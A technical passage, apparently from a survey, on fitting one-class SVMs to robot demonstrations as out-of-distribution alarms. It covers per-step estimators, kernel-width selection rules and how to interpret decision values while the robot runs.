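Pooling states from every time step can also make the estimated support leave out states that every run visits, as Lee and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose every demonstration starts in a region B₀, moves to a separate region B₁ at the next step, and stays there. If a run has T recorded states, B₀ holds 1/T of the pooled probability, which shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. A minimum-volume set that only has to hold 95% of the probability can then exclude B₀ to reduce its volume, and the alarm would go off before the robot moved.

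The OCSVM can do this too. Suppose both regions are tiny compared with the kernel width, and two states have similarity 1 if they are in the same region and 0 otherwise. With T = 100 and ν = 0.05, the start states make up 1% of the data. The cap on individual weights limits their total weight to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, however many demonstrations there are. B₁ gets the remaining 0.8, so ρ = 0.8, and the decision value at every start state is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With runs of 40 steps or fewer, the two regions would share the weight equally and the start states would stay on the boundary.

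Real runs usually spread out more, which reduces the problem. If the later states formed four equal, well-separated clusters instead of one, each would get a weight of 0.2 and the start states would barely stay inside the estimated support. The problem is worst when a brief, distinctive phase accompanies a long phase in a compact region, such as a quick reach followed by lengthy work on one spot. A short phase in the middle of a run, like closing the gripper, can be excluded in the same way. Lowering ν to 0.02 would keep the start states in the support in the two-region example, but on real data it would also make the classifier accept more states that appeared in the demonstrations only by chance.

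### One estimator per time step

Lee and colleagues propose fitting T classifiers, where classifier gₜ uses only the states recorded at step t of each demonstration. The start states then have their own classifier, so later states cannot dominate the fit. States from the same step of separate demonstrations are also much closer to independent draws than consecutive states are. Fitting by step makes the classifiers sensitive to timing as well. If a cylinder were already at the goal at step 3, a pooled classifier would accept the state, but g₃ would reject it.

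Fitting a separate classifier for each time step leaves less data for each one. The cylinder task's 120 demonstrations provide only 120 states per classifier. If the demonstrations are aligned in time, so that step 30 is the same stage of the task in all of them, each classifier has a smaller region to learn and the estimate can improve. If they are not aligned, Lee and colleagues say the amount of data required rises by a factor of T at worst.

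Splitting the data also changes what ν controls. With ν = 0.05, each classifier can exclude up to 6 of its 120 states, and these can come from different demonstrations at each step. Over 100 steps, that allows up to 600 exclusions, an average of five per demonstration. An alarm that goes off at the first negative value could interrupt far more than 5% of good runs.

More expert data will not help if the robot is slower than the expert. A policy that hesitates for ten steps reaches the expert's step-50 states at step 60, and g₆₀ may reject them although nothing is wrong. Lee and colleagues' algorithm pauses the step counter while the robot is recovering, but it does not correct for a slow learned policy. There is also no classifier after the last step of the longest demonstration. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in policies that combine vision and language, avoids a similar problem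 by using a constant alarm threshold, since time-dependent thresholds do not apply to episodes of varying length.

Römer and colleagues found that their detector was more accurate with alarm thresholds that changed with the time step than with a constant one, probably because it then compared each score with scores from the same step of successful runs. But the changing thresholds also caused more false alarms when the policy did subtasks in a different order or with irregular timing.

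*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) indexes its alarm thresholds by raw time step, by relative progress through the run, or by a fixed number of stages, and classifiers could be indexed the same way. If runs last 100 steps, dividing them into ten stages would give each classifier ten times as many states as fitting one classifier per step. However, relative progress is unknown until a run ends, so a live monitor has to assume a total length.

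Another option is to add elapsed time as a coordinate with its own width σₜ. The kernel becomes a product:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)) × exp(−(t − t′)² / (2σₜ²))

With a very small σₜ, only states from the same step count as similar, as if each step had its own classifier. With a very large σₜ, time has no effect. At intermediate values, neighbouring steps share data, and the start states are less likely to disappear from the estimated support because a long phase no longer forms one compact cluster.

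### Matching the closest demonstrated moment

FIDeL dispenses with the clock while the robot runs. For each time step of the demonstrations, Rolland and colleagues store the mean and standard deviation of every image feature in every patch of the image. The detector compares the current image with the stored statistics for all time steps. For each one, it calculates the cheapest way to match the current patches to the stored patches, a calculation known as optimal transport. The anomaly score is the lowest of these costs:

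score = min over t of Wₜ

Here Wₜ is the matching cost for time step t. The step with the lowest cost, t_min, also sets the alarm threshold. A robot working at half speed therefore matches each demonstrated moment for twice as long, and the delay itself does not raise its score.

This approach loses sensitivity to order. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to press buttons in a particular sequence. If it presses them in the wrong order, each image may still closely match some moment in a demonstration. A robot that freezes halfway could also keep matching the same moment indefinitely. Alignment during training also remains an issue, because the stored means average the demonstrations at each time step. If one expert run is much slower than another, the average mixes different stages of the task and the standard deviations grow.

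The same idea works with per-step OCSVMs. The monitor would accept a state if any gₜ is zero or positive there, so the estimated support would be the union of all the regions. Searching only the steps near the previous match would make the monitor somewhat sensitive to order again, but a robot that legitimately skips a step could then set off the alarm.

A window of recent history can also capture order. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) scores a window of past observations and actions instead of a single state. In Grambow and colleagues' test with the misplaced connector, the chance that an abnormal window scored higher than a normal one was 0.78 with windows of 500 readings, or one second, but below 0.4 with shorter windows. The drawback for an OCSVM is the number of dimensions, since ten steps of the 16-number cylinder state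 make 160 coordinates.

### Removing inconsistent demonstrations

More demonstrations do not necessarily make a better detector. On the cabling task, Grambow and colleagues' autoencoder scored 0.86 on the same measure with 10 demonstrations and 0.78 with all 20. They suggest that some demonstrations were better than others, and that extra variety can make a detector less sensitive.

Misimi and colleagues use OCSVMs to filter the demonstrations themselves. A person remotely guided a robot through 525 lettuce grasps. Each one gave a state s, which describes the lettuce's position and shape, and an action a, which describes the gripper's pose, its configuration and how hard to squeeze. One OCSVM, g_S, is fitted to the states alone, and another, g_D, to the state-action pairs. The filter keeps a demonstration if

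g_D(s, a) > 0 or g_S(s) < 0

Misimi and colleagues discard a demonstration only when the lettuce was in a familiar position but the teacher did something unusual with it. When the state itself is unusual, there are too few similar demonstrations to tell whether the action was a mistake. They keep these cases mainly because they consider some guidance for the policy in extreme situations better than none.

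The filter removed 28 of the 525 grasps, and an inspection found badly oriented grippers and poor grips. The learned policy's predictions then explained more of the variation in the teacher's actions, with R² rising from 0.545 to 0.60. If the filter also removed grasps from the validation data, some of that rise could come from easier test cases. The robot then succeeded in 75% of 70 grasps, but Misimi and colleagues report no grasping trial for a policy trained on the unfiltered data.

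A filter like this barely changes the estimated support of the states, because every demonstration it removes has a state that g_S already accepts. It mainly helps the policy and any monitor that also uses actions. It cannot remove a mistake that the teacher makes regularly, because a common mistake looks consistent. It may also remove a rare but correct response to a familiar situation.

### Whether to include actions

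A monitor could use state-action pairs too. If the cylinder is in a familiar place but the policy is about to push it into a forbidden zone, a state-only classifier cannot react until the cylinder has moved. A classifier of pairs could flag the push before it happens. (A separate classifier for states that the policy imitates badly is another way to address this.)

The drawback of including actions is that they add coordinates, which need scaling and more data, and can turn harmless differences in style into alarms. For example, a learned policy may make two small pushes where the expert made one large one. The evidence for including actions is mixed. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, adding planned actions to images improved detection for insertion but worsened it for wiping, and made it slightly worse on average until force was also added. Xu and colleagues compared nine anomaly scores,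 and one of the two that did best in simulation used only observations, while the other also used actions. The first ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons, and the second in 10.

### Whether to include the policy's own successful runs

Learned policies often succeed while moving differently from the expert, for example more slowly or with more jitter. Fitting the classifier to successful policy runs as well as expert runs would stop it from flagging these differences. It would also make familiarity weaker evidence of safety, because a run can succeed after a near miss. Qiao and colleagues labelled their recordings frame by frame and allowed for successful runs that went wrong briefly and then recovered. In the cylinder task, fitting to a run that clips a forbidden zone and still reaches the goal would make the classifier treat the zone as familiar, unless someone checks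 runs for collisions as well as success.

Including policy runs in the fit also has practical drawbacks. Someone has to run the policy before its monitor is ready, and retraining may change the policy's behavior, which would make the old runs less relevant. If policy runs greatly outnumber demonstrations, the fraction ν of states that the classifier leaves out could consist mostly of the expert's states.

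Xu and colleagues fit their scores to expert demonstrations and use successful policy runs only to set the alarm threshold. The expert data still define what counts as familiar, and the threshold allows for some of the ways the policy differs from the expert, but it may not carry over to new conditions. When they set the threshold using runs from ordinary conditions and then tested a real robot on towels that started out crumpled or were an unfamiliar colour, most of the detectors did worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that perhaps they should count as failures.

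## How the Gaussian kernel width changes the estimated support

For the same demonstration states, features and ν, the estimated region can reject almost every new expert run or accept the middle of a forbidden zone, depending mostly on the kernel width σ.

### A very narrow kernel

When σ is much smaller than the distance between any two demonstration states, each state has a similarity of 1 to itself and about 0 to every other state. The table of similarities K approaches the identity matrix, and the dual problem becomes:

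minimise ½ Σᵢ αᵢ²  subject to  Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

When the kernel is much narrower than the distances between the m demonstration states, the solution gives every state the same weight, 1/m. For any ν below 1, this weight is under the cap of 1/(νm), so every state is a support vector and the offset ρ is 1/m. The decision value is 0 at each demonstration state and about −1/m a few kernel widths away from all of them, so the estimated support is m separate points.

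When the kernel is far too narrow, checking the classifier on its training data doesn't reveal the problem, because it accepts all of them, but the next expert run would set off the alarm at almost every step. *Kernel Bandwidth Selection for SVDD* (Peredriy, Kakde and Chaudhuri, 2016) shows the effect on 582 points that fill a star shape. At σ = 0.05, all 582 points are support vectors. At σ = 0.3, the classifier still labels many of the gaps between neighbouring points inside the star as outside. Counting the support vectors is therefore an easy check. If ν is 0.05 and most states are support vectors, the kernel is probably too narrow.

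### A very wide kernel

When σ is much larger than the whole dataset, the exponential is nearly linear:

k(x, x′) ≈ 1 − ‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)

Substituting this into the dual objective, and using the fact that the weights sum to 1, gives:

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≈ ½ − (1/(2σ²)) [ Σᵢ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ‖² ]

Minimising the left side means maximising the bracket. This is the SVDD problem without a kernel, so the fit finds the smallest sphere around the states in the original state space. With centre a = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ and radius R, the decision value is approximately:

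g(x) ≈ (R² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2σ²)

The soft sphere can leave up to νm states outside, but it accepts everything inside, however far from a demonstration. In the star example, when σ is 3 or more, only five support vectors remain, at the tips of the star, and the region is round. The decision value is highest at the centre of the sphere. If the demonstrations pass a forbidden zone on both sides, the centre may be inside the zone, and the classifier would then score that spot as the most familiar on the table.

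Useful widths are between these limits. In *Peak Criterion for Kernel Bandwidth Selection for Support Vector Data Description*, Kakde, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2016) fitted a boundary to 267 points arranged in a banana shape. All 267 were support vectors at σ = 0.1, compared with 86 at 0.4, 30 at 1.1 and 3 above 5. The boundary followed the banana from about 0.4 to 1.1 and then began to lose its shape. The parameter γ has the opposite effect, because a larger γ means a narrower kernel. *H-Alpha Anomalyzer* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalous observations of the Sun, associates a large γ with localised regions that can overfit and a small γ with smoother, broader ones.

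### Two states and the gap between them

The smallest example in which a gap can close has two demonstration states a distance d apart. By symmetry each has a weight of ½, so the offset is

ρ = ½(1 + exp(−γd²))

The midpoint is d/2 from both states, so its kernel sum is exp(−γd²/4) and its decision value is

g(midpoint) = exp(−γd²/4) − ½(1 + exp(−γd²))

Writing u for exp(−γd²/4), the midpoint is inside the estimated support when u⁴ − 2u + 1 ≤ 0. The left side factors into (u − 1)(u³ + u² + u − 1), and u is below 1, so the condition is u³ + u² + u ≥ 1. This requires u to be at least about 0.544, which means:

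γd² ≤ 2.44, or equivalently d ≤ 2.21σ

For two demonstration states a distance d = 1 apart, the decision value at the midpoint is about +0.095 for γ = 1 and −0.217 for γ = 5, so only the wider kernel accepts the midpoint. Both demonstration states have a decision value of exactly 0, so with γ = 1 the midpoint, where the expert never went, scores higher than either of them. The accepted region for γ = 1 also extends about 0.36 to each side of the midpoint, perpendicular to the line between the states. As the kernel widens, this distance grows towards 0.5, the radius of the enclosing sphere.

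### Two paths around an obstacle

Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on both sides, along two long parallel paths a distance d apart, with states recorded densely and evenly. If the weights are also spread evenly along the paths, summing over the length of a path multiplies its contribution by the same factor on the paths and midway between them. This factor cancels when we compare the two locations, so the gap still closes when d is about 2.21σ.

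In the cylinder task, γ is 5, so 2.21σ is about 0.70. If positions are in metres and two routes 40 cm apart differ only in the cylinder's position, a classifier with this kernel would accept the whole strip between them, including any forbidden zone in it. In the real task, other features, such as the position of the arm's tip, also differ between the routes and help to separate them.

The problem is worse when demonstrations surround an obstacle. If the states are spread evenly around a circle, a similar calculation shows that the estimator accepts the centre when the diameter is below about 3.3σ. A surrounded obstacle therefore has to be about 1.5 times as wide as one with a path on each side to stay outside the estimated support.

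A very small σ would keep every obstacle out of the estimated support but would also separate runs that belong together. Suppose neighbouring runs on the same side of an obstacle are 10 cm apart and the routes on opposite sides are 40 cm apart. By the 2.21σ rule, σ must be at least 4.5 cm to join the neighbouring runs and less than 18 cm to keep the obstacle out. If the neighbouring runs were 45 cm apart, no single width would do both. A Gaussian kernel with one width therefore works best when the demonstrations are closer together than the obstacles are wide.

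The choice of σ depends on how sharply the expert's policy varies as well as on density. Laskey points out that a large σ is dangerous when the policy varies sharply, because the correct action may change completely over a distance that is small relative to σ. Even a region without obstacles may need a narrow kernel if the robot must act precisely there.

### Why changing ν does not repair a bad width

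In the two-state example, ν has no effect because the cap on each weight, 1/(2ν), is never below ½. With a very narrow kernel, ν also makes no difference until it reaches 1. With a very wide kernel, raising ν shrinks the sphere and removes the demonstration states furthest from the centre first. An obstacle near the centre therefore stays inside the estimated support until ν is close to 1.

At intermediate kernel widths, the width and ν interact. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, tried to estimate the minimum-volume set containing 95% of the probability of a mixture of Gaussians. When they chose ν in the usual way, so that the region contained at least 95% of the sample, no kernel width gave a good approximation. With ν = 0.4 and 1,000 points, the region was much too small, but the contours of the fitted function followed the tails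 of the distribution well.

They therefore fit the classifier with a fairly large ν, discard its offset ρ, and choose a lower one at which 95% of held-out states are inside the region. This is consistent with Vert and Vert's result, which does not cover the boundary g = 0 itself. Lowering the offset also expands the region without removing any states, whereas refitting with a smaller ν can add states in one place and remove them in another.

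Setting ν = 0.4 makes the classifier slower, because at least 40% of the training states become support vectors. Thomas and colleagues split their data at random, which is fine for independent samples. States within a robot demonstration are not independent, so the held-out set should consist of whole demonstrations, as in any other test of the classifier.

### More features need a wider kernel

Like the standardised joint angles earlier, n independent features with a variance of 1 give two random states a mean squared distance of 2n. At that distance the similarity is:

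exp(−2n / (2σ²)) = exp(−n/σ²)

With σ = 1, the typical similarity is 0.14 for two features but only 0.0000001 for 16. A width that works in a two-dimensional example can therefore put the classifier in the narrow-kernel limit on a robot. To keep the typical similarity constant, σ must grow in proportion to the square root of the number of features.

Correlation between features changes how the squared distances are distributed but not their mean of 2n. Adding three copies of a feature raises the mean squared distance by 6 without giving the classifier any new information. Demonstration states also tend to lie along a few routes, so each has neighbours much closer than the average pair. The √n rule is therefore best used as a starting point for a search over widths.

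Changing the kernel width σ also cannot restore the contrast between near and far states, because with many features most pairs of states are about equally far apart. For n independent, normally distributed features, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two states is √(2/n) of its mean, or about 35% for 16 features and 10% for 200.

The default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sets γ to 1/(n × variance), where n is the number of features and the variance is taken over all the entries in the data table. For standardised features this gives σ = √(n/2) and a typical similarity of about 0.14 whatever n is. Researchers still use this default. Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble*, ran the one-class SVM with scikit-learn's default settings on 27 benchmark datasets with 6 to 617 features. Its ability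 to rank normal examples above abnormal ones ranged from far worse than guessing to nearly perfect. Their paper is about speed and doesn't tune the width, so it doesn't show how much a better σ would have narrowed that range.

### A sweep of widths in a driving simulator

SHIV, a method published in 2016, has an expert label states that are unfamiliar to a learned driving policy and then retrains the policy. Laskey varied the kernel width σ in SHIV and averaged the results over 40 random tracks after 6 rounds of training.

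| σ | Crashes | Labels requested | Typical similarity if each feature had unit variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 4,122 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 3,864 | 0.00001 |
| 150 | 5.9 | 1,859 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 6.1 | 1,524 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 1,536 | 0.64 |
| 350 | 13.2 | 521 | 0.80 |

The last column is exp(−n/σ²) for the 27,926 image features in this task. It relies on an assumption about their variance that may be wrong, but it helps explain why widths in the hundreds were reasonable. At σ = 1 the classifier treats almost everything as unfamiliar, and the car asks for help nearly all the time. At σ = 350 the classifier accepts so much as familiar that the car asks for few labels, and it crashes about twice as often.

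Laskey concludes that SHIV is robust to the choice of σ because the results were similar between 150 and 250. That seems fair for this task within the range he tested. Increasing σ from 150 to 250 reduced the labels by about 17% and raised the crashes by 0.4, so missing the best width by a factor of 1.5 would have made the results only slightly worse.

But this is weaker evidence for a fixed alarm, because SHIV gets new labels and refits its classifier after every round. It can therefore correct some of its early mistakes, while an alarm fitted once to demonstrations cannot. The crash count is also a poor measure of the boundary. The expert averaged 5.4 crashes, and even σ = 1, which makes the estimated support practically useless, resulted in 5.8 because the car requested more labels. The main change between σ = 50 and σ = 150 was that the expert's workload fell by half.

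The sweep does not locate the upper edge of the plateau either. Crashes more than double somewhere between 250 and 350, so the margin at 250 could be anywhere from almost nothing to 40%. These widths also do not apply to other features. In a simulated grasping task with 22 state variables, Laskey used σ = 6. Both 200 and 6 are about 1.2 or 1.3 times the square root of the number of features, as the √n rule would predict for features with similar spreads, but two cases are weak evidence.

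Laskey chose these widths with a grid search on the difference between the policy's actions and the expert's, during a single trial of three rounds. This requires an expert who can label the states the robot reaches. Someone with only recorded demonstrations has to find σ another way. Laskey lists selecting σ automatically as future work.

### The peak criterion

Several methods set σ using only the training states. Overlapping teams at SAS Institute, a statistics software company, developed most of the methods below for SVDD, but the methods apply here unchanged.

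Kakde and colleagues fit the classifier with many widths and record the optimal value of the SVDD objective each time:

V(σ) = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

V is close to 1 for a very narrow kernel and approaches 0 for a very wide one. On two-dimensional shapes, Kakde and colleagues found that the boundary looked best where V fell fastest, which is where its second derivative with respect to σ first reaches zero. They have no theoretical argument for this. To find this point, they refit at small steps of σ, estimate the second derivative from differences, smooth it with a spline, and choose the first widths at which the spline's 95% confidence interval includes zero.

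For datasets with more than two dimensions, they used labels to compute an F₁ score for the chosen widths. F₁ is 1 if the classifier accepts all the normal examples and nothing else, and it falls when the classifier rejects normal examples or accepts abnormal ones. On space shuttle readings with nine features, the peak criterion gave widths from 14 to 18, and the best F₁ was at 17. On a simulated chemical plant with 41 features, it gave widths from 16 to 21. The midpoint of that range reached an F₁ of 0.229, and the best was 0.238 at σ = 11. This comparison is not very informative, because no width did well. On random polygons, the widths chosen by the criterion always reached at least 90% of the best possible F₁.

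The weak point is the second derivative, which is sensitive to noise. On the banana data, Peredriy and colleagues got a width of 0.4 with the spline's default of 100 knots and 0.65 with 40. In their 2018 paper on the trace criterion, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported a peak width of only 5 on the shuttle data, with an F₁ of 0.81 against a best of 0.96. Both papers used 2,000 random training examples from the same class, so the difference probably comes from the sample, the grid or the smoothing.

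The repeated fitting is also slow. Peredriy and colleagues needed almost 44 minutes to try 120 widths on 108,000 examples with 41 features. They save time by fitting to larger and larger random samples until the chosen width settles. On the star data, this required about 17% of the points.

### The mean and median criteria

Chaudhuri, Kakde and colleagues (2017), in *The Mean and Median Criterion for Automatic Kernel Bandwidth Selection*, start from the narrow limit. A usable width has to keep the table of similarities K some distance away from the identity matrix I, so they require

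‖K − I‖ ≥ δ‖I‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and δ is a small tolerance. A standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means shows that this width is large enough:

σ = √( D² / ln((m − 1)/δ²) )

Here D² is the mean squared distance between pairs of training states. It equals 2m/(m − 1) times the sum of the feature variances, so computing it takes only one pass through the data. The mean criterion uses D², and the median criterion replaces it with the median squared distance. Both set δ to √2 × 10⁻⁶, a value that worked for most of the datasets tested.

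The derivation guards only against a kernel that is too narrow, so experiments are needed to check whether the kernel is narrow enough. On random polygons, both criteria reached at least 80% of the best possible F₁, a little worse than the peak criterion. On a dataset with four clusters, they merged two that were close together, while the peak criterion kept them apart. This would be a serious error for a robot, since the gap between two clusters of demonstrations may be where the obstacle is.

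Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that these criteria may not suit data whose pairwise distances have a skewed distribution. Clustered data tends to have such a distribution, and demonstrations that follow two separate routes could easily be an example. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested a simpler, older rule that sets the width to the median distance divided by √2. It did so badly on the two-dimensional shapes that they left it out of the remaining tests.

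Liao, Kakde and colleagues later changed the tolerance. *A New Bandwidth Selection Criterion for Using SVDD to Analyze Hyperspectral Data* (Liao, Kakde and colleagues, 2018) keeps the formula but finds δ by solving

δ = [ln((m − 1)/δ²)]^(−3/2)

The justification for this equation is again empirical, since good widths tended to occur near its solution. This modified mean criterion averaged 87.6% accuracy in classifying the pixels of satellite images of Botswana, the same as the much slower peak criterion. The original mean criterion got 80.2%. The VAR rule, an earlier proposal by Khazai and others that sets the width to the square root of the summed variances, got 84.6%.

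These rules can give very different widths. The widths below are for 2,000 states with 16 independent, normally distributed features of unit variance, where two states are typically about 5.7 apart.

| Rule | σ | Gap closed between two states (2.21σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Median criterion | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| Mean criterion | 0.96 | 2.1 |
| Modified mean criterion | 1.42 | 3.1 |
| scikit-learn default | 2.83 | 6.2 |
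| Median distance divided by √2 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| VAR rule | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The largest width is about four times the smallest. With any of the three largest widths, the estimated support would include the states between two states a typical distance apart, so the rules that choose these widths are more likely to accept states inside an obstacle. With the two smallest, the similarity of a typical pair is below one in ten million, so most new states would fall outside the support unless the demonstrations were much more tightly grouped along their routes than the points in this random cloud.

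### The trace criterion

The trace criterion avoids fitting the classifier altogether. It takes the landmarks of the Nyström approximation, which are the centres of r clusters of states, and measures how well their images can reproduce the image of each demonstration state:

q(σ) = (1/m) Σᵢ k(xᵢ)ᵀ U⁻¹ k(xᵢ)

Here k(xᵢ) lists the similarities between state i and the landmarks, and U is the table of similarities among the landmarks. The terms have the same form as the spectral estimator's F(x), with landmarks in place of the full set of demonstration states. q is near 0 for a very narrow kernel, because each landmark is similar only to itself, and approaches 1 for a very wide kernel. The criterion picks the σ at which q rises fastest.

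In the 2018 comparison, the trace criterion gave a width of 13.1 on the shuttle data and matched the best F₁ of 0.96. It also separated the clusters that the modified mean criterion merged. The most relevant test for robots used simulated spheres and cubes with 5 to 40 dimensions and outliers just beyond their surfaces. The trace criterion's F₁ stayed above 0.9 for single spheres and above 0.7 for single cubes, while the modified mean criterion's F₁ dropped quickly as dimensions were added. For the spheres, the trace criterion took less than a second and the peak criterion took more than 20 seconds.

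Chaudhuri and colleagues say the method may well fail on some kinds of data. They usually use only five landmarks, so q mostly reflects the coarse layout of the data, and a forbidden zone much smaller than the spacing between landmarks would probably have little influence on the chosen width.

None of these tests used robot trajectories, whose near-duplicate states add many very short distances and raise m. This could affect each criterion differently. A sensible approach is to thin the recordings first and then compute two or three of the criteria. Agreement among them gives some reassurance, and if they disagree, the widths they give span a reasonable range to search.

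### What held-out demonstrations cannot detect

One way to search that range is to fit the classifier with each width and check whether it accepts held-out demonstrations. This check reliably detects a kernel that is too narrow, because the classifier rejects new expert states that fall between the old ones. As σ grows, the gaps close and acceptance rises to roughly the level that ν allows. Acceptance then stays high even when the region has become a sphere, so the check does not detect a kernel that is too wide.

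Held-out demonstrations come from the same careful expert, who goes around the obstacle on one side or the other, so none of them tests whether the classifier accepts the space in between. Two classifiers could both accept 95% of new expert states even if one accepts only the region along the two routes and the other also accepts the obstacle. Choosing the width with the highest acceptance tends to give one that is too wide. It is safer to take the narrowest width that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate on whole held-out demonstrations, and then look for separate evidence that it is narrow enough.

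Thomas and colleagues compare kernel widths by the volume of the region each one produces at equal acceptance. For each σ, they adjust the offset until the region contains a fixed share of held-out states, then estimate its volume by sampling random points in a box around the data and counting how many fall in the region. They repeat this for several shares close to the target, such as between 90% and 99%, and choose the σ with the smallest volumes overall. This penalises wide kernels because a region that covers an obstacle has a larger volume for the same acceptance.

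Thomas and colleagues recommend volume-based measures only up to about 10 dimensions, because as dimensions are added, the random points soon all miss the region. A sphere that just fits inside a box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten and about 0.0004% in sixteen, the number of features in the cylinder task's classifier. One could compute the volume over a few important coordinates, such as the position of the cylinder, while holding the others at values from a demonstration. This would measure only a slice of the region, but that may be enough to reveal a filled-in obstacle.

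**Synthetic outliers.** Another option is to generate abnormal states and choose the width that best separates them from the demonstrations. Spreading these states uniformly over a box is closely related to minimising volume and has the same problem in high dimensions, where nearly all of them are so far from the data that almost any width can reject them. Self-adaptive data shifting creates harder examples by finding states at the edge of the data and moving copies of them slightly outwards.

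In the comparison by Chaudhuri and colleagues, this method scored 0.95 on the shuttle data, close to the best possible, but it failed to produce a width for any of the simulated spheres with more than 25 dimensions. They attribute the failure to its search grid, where each width is ten times the previous one, so a good value can fall between two steps. This is easy to fix. A harder problem on a robot is that an invented state may be physically impossible, with the arm's tip somewhere the joint angles cannot put it. Rejecting such a state is weak evidence about the states the robot might reach. An invented state may also be a good one, because the policy often still works just outside the demonstrations.

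Even a few known bad states help in choosing the kernel width, because they only have to set an upper limit on σ. Someone who knows where the forbidden zones are can place the cylinder in each of them, by hand or in simulation, record the features, and check that the decision value is negative. In the example with routes 40 cm apart, a single state in the middle of the obstacle shows that σ has to be below 18 cm, which means a γ above about 15 if positions are in metres. With γ = 5, that state would have a clearly positive decision value, and no number of extra expert runs along the same two routes would have revealed the error.

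The check covers only the hazards that someone thought of. Each bad state should be realistic apart from its hazard. If a cylinder is in a forbidden zone and the arm is also in an odd posture, the estimator might reject the state because of the arm. A good way to create a bad state is to start from a demonstration state and change only what the hazard requires.

Bad states can also be used for fitting. *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification* (2025) proposes a kernel for one-class classifiers that uses negative examples. But a state used for fitting no longer provides an independent test, so some bad states should be held out for checking.

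Sometimes every kernel width σ that accepts the held-out demonstrations also accepts a known bad state. No σ will then give a usable alarm with those features and recordings. More demonstrations near the obstacle would allow a narrower kernel. A feature such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, if the robot can measure it, might separate the demonstrated states from the bad ones directly.

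## Reading the signed decision value while the robot runs

Once the features, ν and the kernel width are fixed, the monitor computes g for each new state and raises an alarm if the value is low enough. Computing g is easy, but setting the alarm threshold is harder because g has no natural unit and zero is usually a poor choice.

### One control cycle

In the cylinder task, one cycle goes like this:

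1. Observe. The robot reads its joint sensors and locates the cylinder, the arm's tip and the goal.
2. Compute the features. The monitor drops the joint angles, as in training. If the fit used rescaled features, it applies the same constants, saved from the demonstrations. Recomputing them from the current run could hide a drift, because a cylinder that stayed 10 cm too far left would become the new average.
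3. Evaluate g at these features.
4. Compare g with a threshold τ.
5. Act. If g is at least τ, the robot carries out the learned policy's action. Otherwise the alarm goes off and something else takes over.

The check covers only the robot's current state, so it does not predict where the next action will lead. Lee and colleagues partly compensate for this by requiring a higher g before the robot takes a larger action.

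Many recent policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. FAIL-Detect, the 2025 detector by Xu and colleagues, computes its score only when the policy plans. If a robot carries out eight actions per plan, a mistake during the first can go undetected for the next seven. An OCSVM on joint and position readings is usually fast enough to run at every step. Some detectors are too slow even for the planning steps. STAC, for example, draws 256 action sequences each time and measures how much they differ from the previous batch. It took 1.45 seconds per time step in simulation, and Xu and colleagues left it out of their tests on real robots.

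### What the sign and the size mean

The sign shows which side of the boundary the state is on, but the size is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues describe decision functions as "natural signed distance functions" to the boundary of the estimated support. The documentation of scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* similarly calls the output a signed distance to the separating hyperplane. That is nearly right, but the output g(x) must be divided by ‖w‖ to give the signed distance from Φ(x) to the hyperplane, and this distance is in the kernel's feature space, not the space the robot moves in.

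Far from the demonstrations, g flattens out at −ρ, so it can't be used to rank distant states. In the example with demonstration states at 0, 1 and 4, ν = 0.5 and γ = 1, ρ is 0.406. The value of g is −0.399 at state 6 and −0.406 at both 8 and 80. The values at 8 and 80 differ by less than a ten-millionth, although 80 is 19 times as far from the nearest demonstration state as 8 is.

A logarithm fixes the ranking. The kernel sum is g(x) + ρ, and far from the data its largest term usually dominates, which gives

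squared distance to the nearest support vector ≈ −ln(g(x) + ρ) / γ

For the states at 8 and 80, this gives 16.9 and 5,776.9, compared with true values of 16 and 5,776. The software has to compute the logarithm directly from the distances because exp(−5,776) rounds to zero.

A state deep inside the estimated support can have a small positive g, so a small value does not mean that the boundary is near. In the limit that Vert and Vert studied, g approaches zero across the whole region the expert visits often. With a very wide kernel, g depends instead on the distance from the centre of the enclosing sphere.

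The decision value g is also not a probability. For two-class SVMs, the usual conversion (Platt scaling) fits an S-shaped curve to decision values with known labels. Que and Lin, in *One-class SVM Probabilistic Outputs*, explain that this fails with one class because there are no labels, and if the signs of g are used as labels instead, the fitted curve jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at g = 0. They instead derive probabilities from the decision values of the training data, and LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, has included one of their methods since version 3.3. The resulting probability describes how typical a state is, not the chance that the run will fail.

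### A guaranteed distance to the boundary

Although g is not a distance, it does give a lower bound on one. If r is the distance from x to a support vector, their similarity is exp(−γr²), which changes with r at a rate of 2γr × exp(−γr²). This rate is highest at r = 1/√(2γ), exactly one kernel width, where it equals √(2γ/e). The kernel sum is a weighted average of such similarities, so it cannot change faster than the steepest of them:

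|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖,  with L = √(2γ/e)

If y is the nearest point on the boundary, g(y) = 0, and therefore:

distance from x to the boundary ≥ |g(x)| / L

With γ = 5, as in the cylinder task, L is about 1.92, so a state with g = 0.1 is at least 0.052 units from the boundary. If the state can change by at most 0.5 units per second, the robot needs at least a tenth of a second to reach the boundary. Lee and colleagues assume such an L in their safety proof but do not give its value.

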